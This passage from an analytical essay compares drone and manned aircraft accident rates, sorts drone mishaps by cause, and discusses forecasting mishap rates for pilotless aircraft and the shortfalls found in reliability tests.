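The lowest figure covers only fatal accidents. AVweb's *NTSB* reports 0.989 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2016, the first time in 50 years that the rate had fallen below 1. The figure of 7.2 covers all accidents in 2009. Under the federal definition, which Jaussi and Hoffmann quote, an event counts as an accident if it involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. Most such accidents kill nobody. NTSB's *Accidents, Fatalities, and Rates, 1992 through 2011, U.S. General Aviation* lists 2,110 accidents in 1992, of which 450 were fatal.

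The 7.2 comes from a comparison in which the Predator, at 7.5, had nearly caught up with general aviation. But the Predator's rate covered only its most serious mishaps. Jaussi and Hoffmann cite an earlier analysis that found 54 Predator mishaps costing at least $20,000 between fiscal 1997 and 2005. The fleet had flown about 140,000 hours by then, so this broader count gives a rate of roughly 38 per 100,000 hours. General aviation's overall rate stayed near 6.8 in the decade to 2012 (Spence 2012, *GA continues on NTSB most wanted list*). This comparison isn't exact either, since $20,000 of damage is minor for a military drone but can be substantial for a private plane. Still, counting lesser accidents for both makes the early Predator look several times worse than general aviation.

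The highest figure comes from a 2014 Air Force article, Stanley's *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time*. It reported that the service's three main drones had 3.23 losses per 100,000 hours, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil accidents, had found a rate of "more than 12" for general aviation. Stanley concluded that the drones were operating more safely.

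The figure of 12 is too high for general aviation as a whole. AOPA's *NTSB notes slight decline in GA accident rate* gives the NTSB's overall rates as 6.84 for 2011 and 6.78 for 2012. The 12 may describe one segment, such as personal flying. Rates do differ between segments, and the military's comparison for 2009 also cited 8.2 for small single-engine private planes.

Replacing 12 with 6.8 still leaves the drones at about half the general aviation rate, but the two rates count different events. The general aviation rate can include a plane that only bent its landing gear, while the drone rate includes only aircraft that were permanently lost. The drone rate should instead be compared with the rate at which private planes are destroyed, which probably lies between their fatal accident rate, still above 1, and their overall rate of 6.8. The drones' rate of 3.23 falls inside that range, so the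 figures don't show which type of aircraft was safer.

Colonel James Marshall, a former safety director at Air Combat Command, told Stanley that he would rather have the Air Force's drones flying over his house than general aviation. To judge the danger to his house, it makes sense to count lost drones, since they are the ones that hit the ground. But most general aviation accidents don't endanger his house. Landing accidents were the largest category of general aviation accidents in 2023, and only two of them were fatal, according to AVweb's *GA Accident Rates Fall, Flights Increase*.

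The denominator is also uncertain, because the NTSB has to estimate how many hours private pilots fly. AOPA, a pilots' association, calls the estimates imperfect. If the estimate is 10 percent too high, the accident rate comes out about 9 percent too low. Published rates differ even for fatal accidents, which are comparatively easy to count. For 2023, AOPA's *McSpadden Report* gives 186 fatal accidents and a rate of 0.65, while the FAA's *2025 General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) gives 200 and a rate of 0.71. Part of the difference may come from the FAA's use of fiscal years. The *McSpadden Report*'s overall accident rate for 2023 is 3.86, so a drone that matched general aviation in 2009 and hadn't improved since would be well behind.

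### Comparing aircraft at the same stage of service

Comparing aircraft over the same calendar years puts newer ones at a disadvantage. The Predator's loss rate for the five years to fiscal 2005 was 14.2, compared with 3.0 for the U-2 spy plane and 1.6 for the A-10 attack aircraft. Jaussi and Hoffmann point out that the Predator fleet was almost new when that period began, while the A-10 fleet had already flown 3.8 million hours.

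They therefore compared the Reaper with six manned aircraft after equal numbers of flight hours. They chose fixed-wing jets for which the US Air Force was a first customer, and left out trainers and cargo aircraft. For each type they calculated the cumulative Class A rate at 100,000 flight hours and again after each 50 percent increase in hours, up to 1,139,063. Some fleets hadn't flown that much, so their comparisons stop earlier.

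| Manned aircraft | Rate at 100,000 hours (Reaper: 11.5) | Last point compared, in hours | Manned rate there | Reaper rate there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 fighter | 15.2 | 1,139,063 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| F-15 fighter | 10.6 | 1,139,063 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| A-10 attack aircraft | 12.6 | 1,139,063 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| U-2 spy plane | 13.3 | 506,250 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| B-1 bomber | 5.3 | 506,250 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| F-22 fighter | 6.4 | 225,000 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

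Jaussi and Hoffmann used a chi-square test to decide which differences were significant. At each point they squared the gap between the two rates and divided it by the rate of whichever aircraft had the lower total, then added up the results. Only the F-16 differed significantly from the Reaper, and its record was worse.

The table is more useful than the chi-square test, which is meant for counts. With rates, the test's result depends on the unit. Stating the same rates per million hours would have made every chi-square value ten times as large, and all six aircraft would have differed significantly from the Reaper. The data points also overlap, because each cumulative rate includes all the earlier mishaps. Jaussi and Hoffmann acknowledge that their use of the test is unusual and say they mean it to describe the differences rather than support statistical conclusions.

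The underlying counts avoid both problems. By 1,139,063 hours, the Reaper had had about 40 Class A mishaps and the F-16 about 77, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The F-15 and the A-10 had each had about 44, which is statistically indistinguishable from 40. These counts therefore still support the study's main finding that, over its first million hours, the Reaper did about as well as the F-15 and the A-10 and better than the F-16.

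But those three jets passed a million hours in the mid-1980s. The Reaper had the benefit of another quarter-century of progress in engines, maintenance and accident investigation, so matching them is a modest achievement. The F-22 is the closest contemporary, since it reached 100,000 hours a year after the Reaper. In *Rise of the Robots?*, an article in a Royal Air Force journal, Doyle counts 11 Class A mishaps for the Reaper and 6 for the F-22 in their first 100,000 hours. If the two aircraft were equally prone to mishaps, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The F-22 looked safer at that point, but by 225,000 hours the counts were about 14 and 13, and the F-22's lifetime rate has since risen to three times the Reaper's.

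The U-2 is a doubtful choice for the group. Doyle left it out of his equal-hours comparison because the Air Force's records for it start in 1970, well into its service, and so miss its early flying hours. The choice of drone also matters. Jaussi and Hoffmann left out the Predator because it has a piston engine, whereas Doyle included it and got a less favourable result. Over the first 800,000 hours, he found mean rates of 9.3 for the Predator, 8.1 for the F-16 and 4.4 for the A-10.

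Favourable comparisons often use the F-16. In 2005 Pentagon planners reported that the larger drones were tracking the F-16's record at the same stage, and a Safety Center analyst told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the drones' rate for fiscal 2011 was lower than the F-16's. Doyle notes that the F-16 has by far the highest accident rate of any manned fighter or attack aircraft in the active US fleet when measured this way. Matching it is therefore the easiest test available. Stanley also compared the Reaper with the early F-16, but mistakenly put the fighter's early rate at 3.68, less than a quarter of the 15.2 in the table, which made the drone look worse.

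### Why early comparisons were so much worse

In 2009, Pentagon planners wrote that drones had historically suffered mishaps at "one to two orders of magnitude" above the manned rate, or ten to a hundred times as often. Jaussi and Hoffmann, who quote this, found that the Reaper's mishap rate was roughly the same as that of manned aircraft. Both findings can be true because they are based on different comparisons.

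The Predator's earliest rate, 44 mishaps per 100,000 hours, is 37 times the rate for all manned Air Force aircraft in fiscal 2023. The gap is much smaller when aircraft are compared at equal maturity. The growth curve fitted to the Predator's record implies about 25 mishaps in its first 100,000 hours, compared with 15.2 for the F-16 and 6.4 for the F-22. The Predator's figure is still the highest of the three, at about 1.6 times the F-16's and 4 times the F-22's.

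Immaturity is a less convincing explanation for the gap in fiscal 2023, when drones had 2.5 times the manned rate of Class A mishaps. By then the Reaper had flown well over 2.6 million hours. The mix of aircraft probably explains some of the gap, because the manned total includes transports and trainers, while most of the drones were single-engine aircraft on long military missions. An official budgeting for accidents should still use the service-wide rates, because the budget has to cover the existing fleet. The equal-maturity rates are better for judging whether a new drone is developing normally.

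Service-wide manned rates also change over time. Across all the armed forces, the rate of Class A mishaps was 55 percent higher in fiscal 2024 than four years earlier, according to the Associated Press's *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025). A drone fleet with a constant rate would have seemed to improve by comparison. The rate also depends somewhat on which mishaps are counted. For fiscal 2024, the Naval Safety Command (2024) gives a rate of 1.41 for all Class A aviation mishaps, but 1.15 for flight mishaps in manned aircraft alone.

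### Hours, flights and accepted risk

All these rates use flight hours, which favours aircraft on long missions because they take off and land less often per hour. The rate per flight is the rate per hour multiplied by the average flight length in hours. If Reaper flights last 20 hours and F-22 flights last two, the Reaper has 2.3 × 20 = 46 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flights and the F-22 has 7.0 × 2 = 14. The Reaper's mishap rate is then about a third of the F-22's per hour but more than three times the F-22's per flight. These flight lengths are only illustrative, but the ranking reverses whenever the Reaper's average flight is more than about three times as long as the F-22's.

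The better unit depends on what the aircraft is used for. A commander who needs a camera above a road all day needs hours of flight, so the accident rate per hour is the relevant one. The rate per flight is more informative for a delivery service, which needs to complete trips, however long each one takes.

Accident rates also depend on how much risk people choose to take. Air Force Times notes that drones often seem more dispensable because they have no one on board and are cheaper to replace than most manned aircraft. A commander can reasonably send a drone into weather that would be unacceptable for a crew. Some later Predators could release anti-icing fluid over their wings, but according to Doyle, units often removed the system on operations to carry more fuel or weapons.

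A Predator crash in Afghanistan on 29 March 2013 shows how hard this effect is to measure. A weather technician had advised the crew, who were in North Dakota, to leave the area by 10:00 because of an approaching storm front. At 9:45 a base that expected an imminent attack asked for support, and the crew and the technician agreed to stay up to 30 minutes longer. Lightning struck the ground within ten nautical miles at 9:56. The aircraft started to leave at 10:28, entered cloud seven minutes later and lost its data link at 10:39. Investigators concluded that lightning had damaged its electrical circuits. Jaussi and Hoffmann suggest that the crew's own safety might have influenced the decision to stay, but the accident board found no evidence that human factors contributed.

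If the crew did take a greater risk because nobody was on board, the crash reflects the value of protecting the base more than the aircraft's reliability. Nobody has a count of such decisions, so forecasters have no sound way to subtract the resulting crashes from the drone rate. But if the new system's users will be as willing to lose it as drone crews are to lose a drone, the drone rate already includes roughly the right amount of risk-taking. If the system will carry people or work close to them, its users will probably be more cautious, but each failure may do more harm.

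### Choosing a reference class

Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. A single Reaper flight is a drone flight, a flight by a single-engine aircraft and a flight over the Middle East, and each of these classes has its own accident rate. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that don't define it as a frequency. He proposed treating all probabilities as conditional, such as the probability of a crash given that the flight is of a certain kind. Forecasters then don't need to find a single true rate, but they still have to decide which conditions to use.

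A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the decision and the outcome that matters to it. People under a flight path care about falling aircraft, while a maintenance budget depends on repair bills.
2. Count that outcome in the same way for both systems. If the available definitions differ, work out which system benefits.
3. Choose the unit of exposure that fits the intended use.
4. List several candidate classes before looking up their rates, and give a reason for each. One might do the same job, another might be equally new, and a third might have a similar design. Few classes will match on everything. The MC-12, a manned reconnaissance plane, does a job much like the early Predator's, but it derives from a civil aircraft that had flown for decades, so it can't serve as an example of a new design.
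5. Calculate each rate with its interval and report them all. If they disagree, look for the feature that separates them and ask where the new system stands on it.

Averaging the classes cannot replace the last step, because the average of the T-6's 0.2 and the F-22's 7.0 is 3.6, which is far from both figures.

Suppose that an air force wants to replace its U-2s with a new type of drone and asks how many aircraft it will lose. The outcome is a destroyed aircraft and the product is surveillance time, so the unit is the flight hour. The U-2 fleet flew about 13,000 hours a year in the five years to fiscal 2005. Three classes are reasonable candidates:

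| Class | Losses per 100,000 hours | 95% interval | Expected losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2, fiscal 2001 to 2005 | 3.0 | 0.4 to 11 | 0.4 |
| Predator, fiscal 2001 to 2005 | 14.2 | 8 to 23 | 1.8 |
| Reaper, lifetime to fiscal 2021 | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.2 | 0.2 |

The loss rates of the two drone classes differ by a factor of nine. The obvious difference between them is maturity, since the Predator was new in those years and the Reaper's record is mostly that of an established aircraft, but the Reaper is also a better design. The air force should plan to lose about two drones a year at first, and perhaps one every five years later if the new type develops as the Reaper did. The U-2's rate is based on only two losses, too few to tell whether a mature drone would be safer than the U-2 it replaces.

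## Sorting accidents by cause

Suppose the air force in the last example considers replacing its U-2s with an aircraft that has no remote crew either, so that software makes the decisions in flight. The Reaper's 1.6 losses per 100,000 hours are still an obvious starting point, but pilot error caused some of those losses. The new aircraft would avoid those errors, but its software would have to land it, turn back from a storm and deal with a dead engine, and could fail at any of these jobs. The engine is about as likely to fail whoever is flying.

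The air force therefore has to split the base rate by cause before applying it. Simply subtracting the share of drone accidents that involve human error would assume that software never fails at anything the crew used to do. For the Predator, a widely repeated figure for that share is 80 percent, which would leave a rate only a fifth as high, but the figure covers just three years.

### Shares by type of aircraft

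In *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, Williams (2004) sorted military drone accidents by cause for the Federal Aviation Administration. He first put each accident into one or more broad categories, including human factors, maintenance and aircraft failure. Human factors included the crew's mistakes as well as displays and alarms that misled the crew. He then sorted the human factors accidents by specific problem. He relied on the causes stated in the records, the opinions of safety staff and his own judgement.

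| Aircraft | Accidents | Human factors | Aircraft failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow (Army) | 24 | 21% | 67% |
| Pioneer (Navy and Marines) | 239 | 28% | 65% |
| Hunter (Army) | 32 | 47% | 50% |
| Predator (Air Force) | 12 | 67% | 42% |

The rows don't add up to 100 percent because some accidents fall into two categories and the table leaves out the smaller categories. Williams also had three Global Hawk reports, too few for percentages. The Predator sample is small too, so its share is uncertain. Eight accidents out of 12 are compatible with a true share from about 35 to 90 percent.

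Much of the variation comes from how people land these aircraft. On the Hunter and the Pioneer, an external pilot stands beside the runway with a controller like those used for model aircraft. When the aircraft flies towards the pilot, the left and right controls are reversed from the pilot's point of view. Landing errors played a part in 46 of the Pioneer's 68 human factors accidents and 7 of the Hunter's 15.

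The Shadow takes off from a launcher and lands automatically, so it has no external pilot to make takeoff and landing errors. But failures of the landing system contributed to 6 of its 24 accidents, or 25 percent. On the Hunter, external pilots' takeoff and landing errors contributed to at most 10 of 32 accidents, or 31 percent. Automating a task can therefore mean that its failures are classified as equipment failures instead of human errors. We can't tell from these shares which method was safer without knowing the number of landings.

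### The levels of human error

Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues at the Air Force applied a single method to drone mishaps from all the services. They examined 221 mishaps from 1994 to 2003, each costing more than $20,000, and found human factors in 133 of them, or 60 percent, according to Adams (2005). They were surprised that experienced military pilots made as many errors of judgement as enlisted operators who had never trained as pilots.

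Their method was the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS. Shappell (2005), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, presents it as an adaptation of the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents. In that model, an organisation has several layers of defence with holes in them, and an accident happens when the holes line up. HFACS has four levels, which recent Reaper crashes can illustrate:

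- Unsafe acts are errors and violations by the people doing the job. In September 2022 a pilot who needed full power to abandon a low approach moved the throttle to idle.
- Preconditions make such acts more likely. In the same accident the aircraft's camera had just failed, which disoriented and distracted all four crew members, according to Air Combat Command.
- Unsafe supervision covers failures by the people in charge. In September 2023 an overbearing supervisor made an inexperienced pilot's errors worse and the aircraft crashed into the sea, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes.
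- Organisational influences include policies, training and budgets. An example is the lack of a rule requiring a test flight after a Reaper's engine change.

HFACS encourages investigators to look beyond the last person to touch the controls, but its labels can be too general for a designer. Williams describes an Army study that used it to code 18 human-error accidents and attributed a third of them to decision errors. He objects that such results don't identify the faulty display or procedure. Anyone assessing a pilotless system needs that detail. Software that reads the sensor directly may avoid an accident in which the pilot missed a badly designed warning, but if the pilot misjudged a storm, the software will have to make the same judgement.

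### One crash, several causes

The loss of a Reaper on 31 August 2025 could be classified under either human or equipment causes. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* reconstructs the flight from its data logs.

Late in the mission, the measured fuel flow jumped from 163 to 280 pounds per hour. The engine's torque dropped to zero and its speed fell from 92.6 to 64 percent. The aircraft automatically tried to restart the engine five seconds later, and again almost six minutes after the failure. About a minute after the second attempt, the crew followed their checklist and tried a manual restart, then tried once more, which the checklist didn't require. None of the four attempts worked.

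White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, reports that the Reaper flew without power for nearly ten minutes. A liaison officer told the crew to try for a soft landing. They changed the landing site several times, looking for flat ground away from populated areas, and lowered the landing gear. The link dropped out below 2,000 feet, and the gear collapsed when the aircraft hit the ground. US forces removed the sensitive equipment and destroyed the rest of the aircraft.

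Investigators blamed a wire inside the fuel control unit, which regulates fuel flow to the engine. The wire had probably rubbed against the unit's casing until it sent a stray voltage to the fuel shutoff valve, closing it. Nobody could examine the wreckage, but the manufacturer, General Atomics, reproduced the strange fuel reading in its laboratory by suddenly closing such a valve. The board reached its finding by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning it considered this cause more likely than not. U.S. Air Force investigators found that another Reaper had crashed 44 seconds after takeoff in November 2023 because of an undetermined fault in the same component.

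The official cause is therefore mechanical, but people had several chances to catch the fault. The engine company's standard inspection leaves the top cover of the fuel control unit on, so an inspector wouldn't see a damaged wire inside. Most military aircraft need a test flight after an engine change, but the Reaper doesn't. Nobody had told the crew that the engine was new, though knowing probably wouldn't have helped them restart it.

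The investigators also listed three HFACS factors: automation that created a hazard, inadequate planning or briefing, and unclear or inadequate guidance. They listed the second even though they had found no evidence that planning contributed to the accident. A study that sorts accidents by main cause would put this crash under equipment, but one that counts every accident with an HFACS factor would put it under human factors, although a pilotless Reaper with the same wire would also have lost its engine.

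### Why studies disagree

Published estimates of the share of drone accidents attributed to human error range from 17 to 80 percent. Adams cites a 2003 Pentagon reliability study for the 17 percent figure and says that other studies before Tvaryanas's found shares of 34 to 51 percent.

Some of this spread comes from the mix of aircraft, because a pooled figure mainly reflects whichever aircraft had the most accidents. Adding up the four rows of Williams's table gives human factors in 96 of 307 accidents, or 31 percent. That is close to the Pioneer's share and less than half the Predator's, because the Pioneer had more than three-quarters of the accidents.

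Counting rules matter as much. *Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the 30 most serious Predator mishaps from fiscal 1997 to 2006. Fifteen of them happened by the end of fiscal 2003, and the Air Force Safety Center had attributed nine of those mainly to equipment or maintenance and six to the crew. But 13 of the 15 had an equipment problem among their causes, so the equipment share is 60 percent by main cause and 87 percent by any cause. Williams drew his 12 Predator accidents from Air Force drone reports covering December 1999 to December 2003, so the two samples must overlap heavily. He found human factors in 67 percent, compared with the Safety Center's 40 percent, largely because he could assign an accident to both categories.

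Studies also differ in which events they include. Tvaryanas counted mishaps costing as little as $20,000, whereas Williams's Air Force sample had only Class A mishaps. Nullmeyer and colleagues quote the Pentagon's low figures as 16 percent for the Predator and 2 percent for the Reaper. These figures appear to describe sources of system failure, which would include critical failures that did not end in a loss.

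Finally, analysts see different evidence. The Air Force usually investigates a serious crash twice, once for safety and once for a public report. Williams mostly had one-page summaries of the public reports, while Nullmeyer and colleagues could read the safety investigators' detailed discussion of human factors. Analysts with the longer document will tend to find more contributing causes. Accounts of the same study can also differ. Adams reports 60 percent for Tvaryanas's study, but Nullmeyer and colleagues give 68 percent, perhaps because they also counted maintenance workers' errors.

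### Where the 80 percent comes from

AVweb reported that a 2007 Air Force study attributed 80 percent of Predator accidents to human error. The same figure appears in the study by Nullmeyer and colleagues, but only for fiscal 2004 to 2006, when operators were the main cause of 12 of 15 Class A mishaps. Over the study's full ten years, the share was about 60 percent.

Even the three-year figure is a little uncertain. Another passage in the paper implies 11 operator mishaps rather than 12, which would make the operator share 73 percent. One of its authors, Robert Herz, gave 71 percent for 2003 to 2006, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Predator accidents blamed on crew error*. Because there were only 15 accidents, reclassifying one changes the share by almost seven percentage points.

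The rise from 40 to 80 percent sounds as if crews were getting worse. Herz pointed to the Air Force's rush to train pilots and send them to war with "the bare minimum training required", Fox News' *Human Error Behind Most Predator Crashes* reported. The mishap rates suggest a different explanation. Nullmeyer and colleagues give about 23 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours for the first period and just under 11 for the second. Multiplying each rate by the shares gives separate rates for crews and for everything else:

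| Predator Class A mishaps | Fiscal 1997 to 2003 | Fiscal 2004 to 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Share mainly due to crew | 40% | 80% |
| Crew mishaps per 100,000 hours | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| Equipment and maintenance mishaps per 100,000 hours | 13.8 | 2.2 |

The rate of mishaps caused by crews barely changed. Their share of all mishaps doubled because the other causes became much rarer, a drop that chance alone would produce only about once in 300 times. Inexperience may still have mattered by cancelling out improvements in the control station or in procedures, but the 80 percent share mostly reflects better equipment. A forecaster should therefore use a separate rate for each cause, since a cause's share can change even when its rate does not.

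### When automation misleads the crew

Many accidents classed as crew error began with a mismatch between what the aircraft was doing and how its controls were set. On 22 August 2023, a Reaper touched down normally at Kanoya Air Base in Japan. Its pilot moved the throttle lever to idle, as procedure required. Three seconds later the uplink from the ground station failed, setting off a loud beep and a red warning. According to the U.S. Air Force investigation, the aircraft's software responded by setting the engine to full power for a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away.

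The lever in the ground station was still at idle, so when the link returned and control went back to the lever, the aircraft lost the power it needed to climb and crashed. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2025) gives two causes, the loss of the uplink and the crew's response. The pilot did not carry out the go-around procedure, and the sensor operator did not check the throttle and pitch settings.

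Another Reaper crashed in Africa less than six months later, on 11 February 2024, after a similar mismatch. Its automatic takeoff system had set the engine to full power. The next checklist item, quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident General Atomics MQ-9A Reaper 13-4231, Sunday 11 February 2024*, was to move the throttle to 100 percent as well. The pilot missed that step and then switched to manual control at a lower altitude than intended. The thrust dropped, and the pilot pushed the throttle forward too late to prevent the crash. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* attributes the crash to the pilot and lists poor crew coordination as a contributing factor.

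In both accidents, the software had correctly set full power, and the aircraft lost it when control passed to a pilot. The pilots' omissions can fairly be called errors, but the design is also open to question because it let a lever in the wrong position cancel full power close to the ground. If the software had held its setting until the lever matched, both aircraft might have survived.

Williams describes an accident involving two Shadow aircraft. The first was damaged when its landing system failed. The crew sent a command to stop its engine, but the aircraft never received it because its antenna was disabled. The ground station kept the command active pending an acknowledgement. The crew then used the same station to take control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land. That aircraft received the command, its engine stopped and it crashed. Williams classified the accident as both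 a procedural error, because the crew had skipped checklist items before the handover, and a display problem, because nothing clearly showed them that the command was still active.

Removing the pilot would not necessarily prevent this kind of accident. Two programs can exchange control of an aircraft, or inherit an old command, with no person involved. Johnson and Shea, who studied a drone crash near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006, called it ironic that greater reliance on autonomy makes other kinds of interaction between people and systems more important.

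### What changes without a pilot

The table below assumes that nobody on the ground controls the aircraft during flight.

| Cause | Example | Effect of removing the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Power and airframe failures | A faulty wire shuts off a Reaper's fuel | Keeps it. Software also has to handle the emergency. |
| Lost link | A Predator flies on until it runs out of fuel | Removes it if the onboard computer can finish the flight alone. Keeps it if the aircraft needs a remote computer or human approval. |
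| Crew error | A Predator crew does handover steps in the wrong order and switches off the engine | Removes slips of the hand. Moves decisions about route, speed and risk to software and its designers. |
| Crew-automation confusion | A lever left at idle cancels a go-around | Removes it if nobody can take over. Similar confusion between programs moves to designers. |
| Weather | Lightning damages a Predator's circuits | Keeps it. Moves the decision to fly near a storm to software or to whoever assigns the mission. |
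| Maintenance | Technicians set up a Reaper's throttle wrongly | Keeps it. Software updates add new opportunities for mistakes. |

Few real accidents have causes in only one row. In the maintenance example, the pilot doing the preflight inspection skipped part of the checklist and didn't notice the incorrect setting. When a different pilot later tried to change altitude, the throttle commanded reverse thrust, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Doomed Reaper*. An autonomous aircraft might not have that throttle, but technicians would still configure its other settings.

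The share of accidents involving a lost link is especially easy to misread, because losing the link causes some crashes but not others. The Daily Herald reported that links failed or were disrupted in more than a quarter of the worst military drone crashes. The U.S. Air Force's *Loss of control caused Predator crash* (2005) reports that the crew of the Predator in the table, lost in January 2005, never regained contact with it after rebooting two malfunctioning control stations. The Reaper that crashed in August 2025 also lost its link, but only moments before it hit the ground, so a better radio would not have prevented the crash.

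An accident involving weather can also count as crew error. Williams put six Pioneer accidents under human factors because they involved pilots' decisions about the weather. Software that made better decisions would prevent some of these crashes, but weather would remain a hazard, particularly for small aircraft. Williams cites a Pentagon comparison in which a tenth of an inch of ice on a Pioneer's wings is equivalent to an inch on a Boeing 747's.

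When software takes over a pilot's tasks, it can fail in ways that a human pilot would be unlikely to. In November 2000, ground handling damaged the antennas of a Navy Fire Scout helicopter. Its altimeter then read 2 feet while it was hovering at 500. After receiving the command to land, it descended 2 feet, and its control system registered a landing and shut down the engine, as designed. *Confused Predator*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a long Predator flight on which a coolant leak left a temperature sensor exposed to the air. The engine's computer treated the low reading as a cold start, overrode the pilot's commands and enriched the fuel mixture. The crew followed the correct procedures but still had to bring the aircraft down in the sea.

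For a rough forecast, the six rows can be reduced to two rates:

pilotless mishap rate = E + k × C

E is the mishap rate from causes that remain, C is the rate from crew error, and k is the software's failure rate at the crew's tasks divided by the crew's own. For the Predator in fiscal 2004 to 2006, E was about 2.2 mishaps per 100,000 hours and C about 8.8. If the software never fails at those tasks, k is 0 and the forecast is 2.2. If it fails half as often as the crew, the forecast is 6.6. If it fails equally often, the rate stays at 11, and if it fails twice as often, the rate rises to almost 20.

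Subtracting the 80 percent means assuming that k is 0. The accident record provides E and C but not k, which has to come from tests of the software on the same tasks. E may also change, because a pilotless aircraft needs no satellite link for steering but carries more computers that can break.

### Accidents that crews prevent

The formula still favours the pilotless system, because it counts the accidents that crews cause but not the ones they prevent. Cause tables cover only accidents, so they leave out flights in which the crew noticed a problem and landed safely.

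Williams mentions one such case in passing. During a Coast Guard test of an Altair drone, one control station handed the aircraft over to another whose fuel switch was in the wrong position. The engine died, but the aircraft was high enough for a restart. Adams quotes a NASA finding that playing the aircraft's noise to its operators had "potentially saved the UAVs in some cases". The crew of the August 2025 Reaper couldn't save the aircraft, but they steered it away from populated areas, which a table of causes doesn't record.

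Some of these rescues would be unnecessary without a crew. The Altair's emergency arose from a handover between two control stations, and a pilotless aircraft might not have such handovers. Automation also prevents accidents, as when a drone that has lost its link flies home by itself, and it would still do so without a crew. Crew rescues therefore matter only when the hazard would remain without a crew and the software would fail to handle it.

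This adds a third term to the formula:

pilotless mishap rate = E + k × C + m × S

S is the rate at which crews now prevent accidents from the remaining hazards, and m is the share of those accidents that the software would not prevent. If crews prevent 10 accidents per 100,000 hours and the software would miss 30 percent of them, the forecast rises by 3. With C at 8.8, software that fails half as often as the crew would lower the forecast by 4.4, so the added 3 would cancel more than two-thirds of that benefit.

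Nobody has measured S for the Predator or the Reaper. *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008) came somewhat closer to the necessary data by including lesser safety incidents among its 95 Predator events. But a pilot who corrects a problem early may have nothing to report.

A developer testing a system with human supervisors can do better by recording every time a supervisor takes over. Suppose supervisors intervene 20 times in 10,000 hours and the test ends without a crash. If independent reviewers judge that between two and six of those interventions prevented a crash, the software alone would have crashed 20 to 60 times per 100,000 hours.

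## Measuring the gap between requirements, tests and service

No accident record covers how often software fails at a pilot's tasks, so that rate has to come from tests. The test histories of earlier drones give some idea of how far to trust a rate measured that way. The Predator, Reaper and Gray Eagle all failed more often than the military's requirements allowed, in one case 15 times as often, and the services used them anyway.

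The figures come from the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). DOT&E oversees the services' operational tests and judges whether each system is "effective" and "suitable". "Effective" means that ordinary users can accomplish their missions with the system. "Suitable" means roughly that it works when they need it, which depends on reliability, repair time, spare parts and training.

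### Required and demonstrated hours

The reliability requirements for these drones set a minimum for the average number of hours between critical failures or similar interruptions. Dividing the required hours by the demonstrated hours gives the system's failure rate as a multiple of the rate the requirement allowed.

| System | Failure counted | Required hours | Demonstrated hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
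| Reaper | Critical failure | 500 | 32.8 | 15.2 |
| Gray Eagle radar | System abort | 500 | 97 | 5.2 |
| Gray Eagle ground station | System abort | 150 | 44 | 3.4 |
| Gray Eagle camera payload | System abort | 500 | 218 | 2.3 |
| Gray Eagle aircraft | System abort | 100 | 55 | 1.8 |
| Predator | Mission-affecting failure | 40 | 36 | 1.1 |

DOT&E's *MQ-9 Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)* summarises the initial operational test that produced the Reaper's figures. DOT&E's *MQ-1C Gray Eagle* covers a test in California in the summer of 2012, and DOT&E's *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System* gives the Predator's figures.

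The geometric mean of the six ratios (the sixth root of their product) is about 3.3. A single very large ratio raises this mean less than it raises the ordinary average, which is 4.8 here.

The 3.3 figure is rough because four of the six rows describe parts of one system, the Gray Eagle, in one test. If the Gray Eagle counts once, the mean for the three systems is 3.7. The mean of the five rows without the Reaper is 2.4. The three kinds of failure also have different definitions, so the hours in one row aren't comparable with the hours in another.

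DOT&E estimated the Predator's 36 hours from real missions during a deployment to Europe between March 1996 and December 1997, rather than from an operational test. The Air Force approved the requirement in July 1997, over a year into that deployment, and a requirement is easier to come close to when the people writing it already know how the aircraft performs.

Chance can also explain some of the shortfall. The Gray Eagle unit flew 1,090 hours, so an average of 218 hours between camera failures means there were about five failures. The 95 percent Poisson interval for five failures is one every 93 to 680 hours, which includes the required 500. The aircraft had about 20 aborts, which gives an interval of one every 35 to 89 hours, entirely below the required 100.

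All six rows show a shortfall, but many weapons meet their requirements. The National Research Council reports that half of the 52 systems DOT&E evaluated for Congress from 2006 to 2011 missed their reliability thresholds. DOT&E judged 30 percent of the 52 unsuitable, yet the Pentagon cancelled none. Results were worse in the late 1990s. The Pentagon estimated that 20 percent of operational tests of major systems met their reliability requirements between 1996 and 2000, down from 41 percent between 1985 and 1990.

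### What the hours mean for a mission

The Poisson formula for a test without failures also gives the chance of finishing a mission without one:

P = e^(−t/M)

where t is the length of the mission and M is the average number of hours between failures. The Predator's missions in Europe lasted 10.9 hours on average. With M at 36, the formula gives 74 percent, which matches the share of missions that DOT&E found had ended without a system abort, leaving out those affected by weather. For the 25-hour missions in the Air Force's requirements, the formula gives only 50 percent. DOT&E warned that longer flights might also have a higher failure rate per hour.

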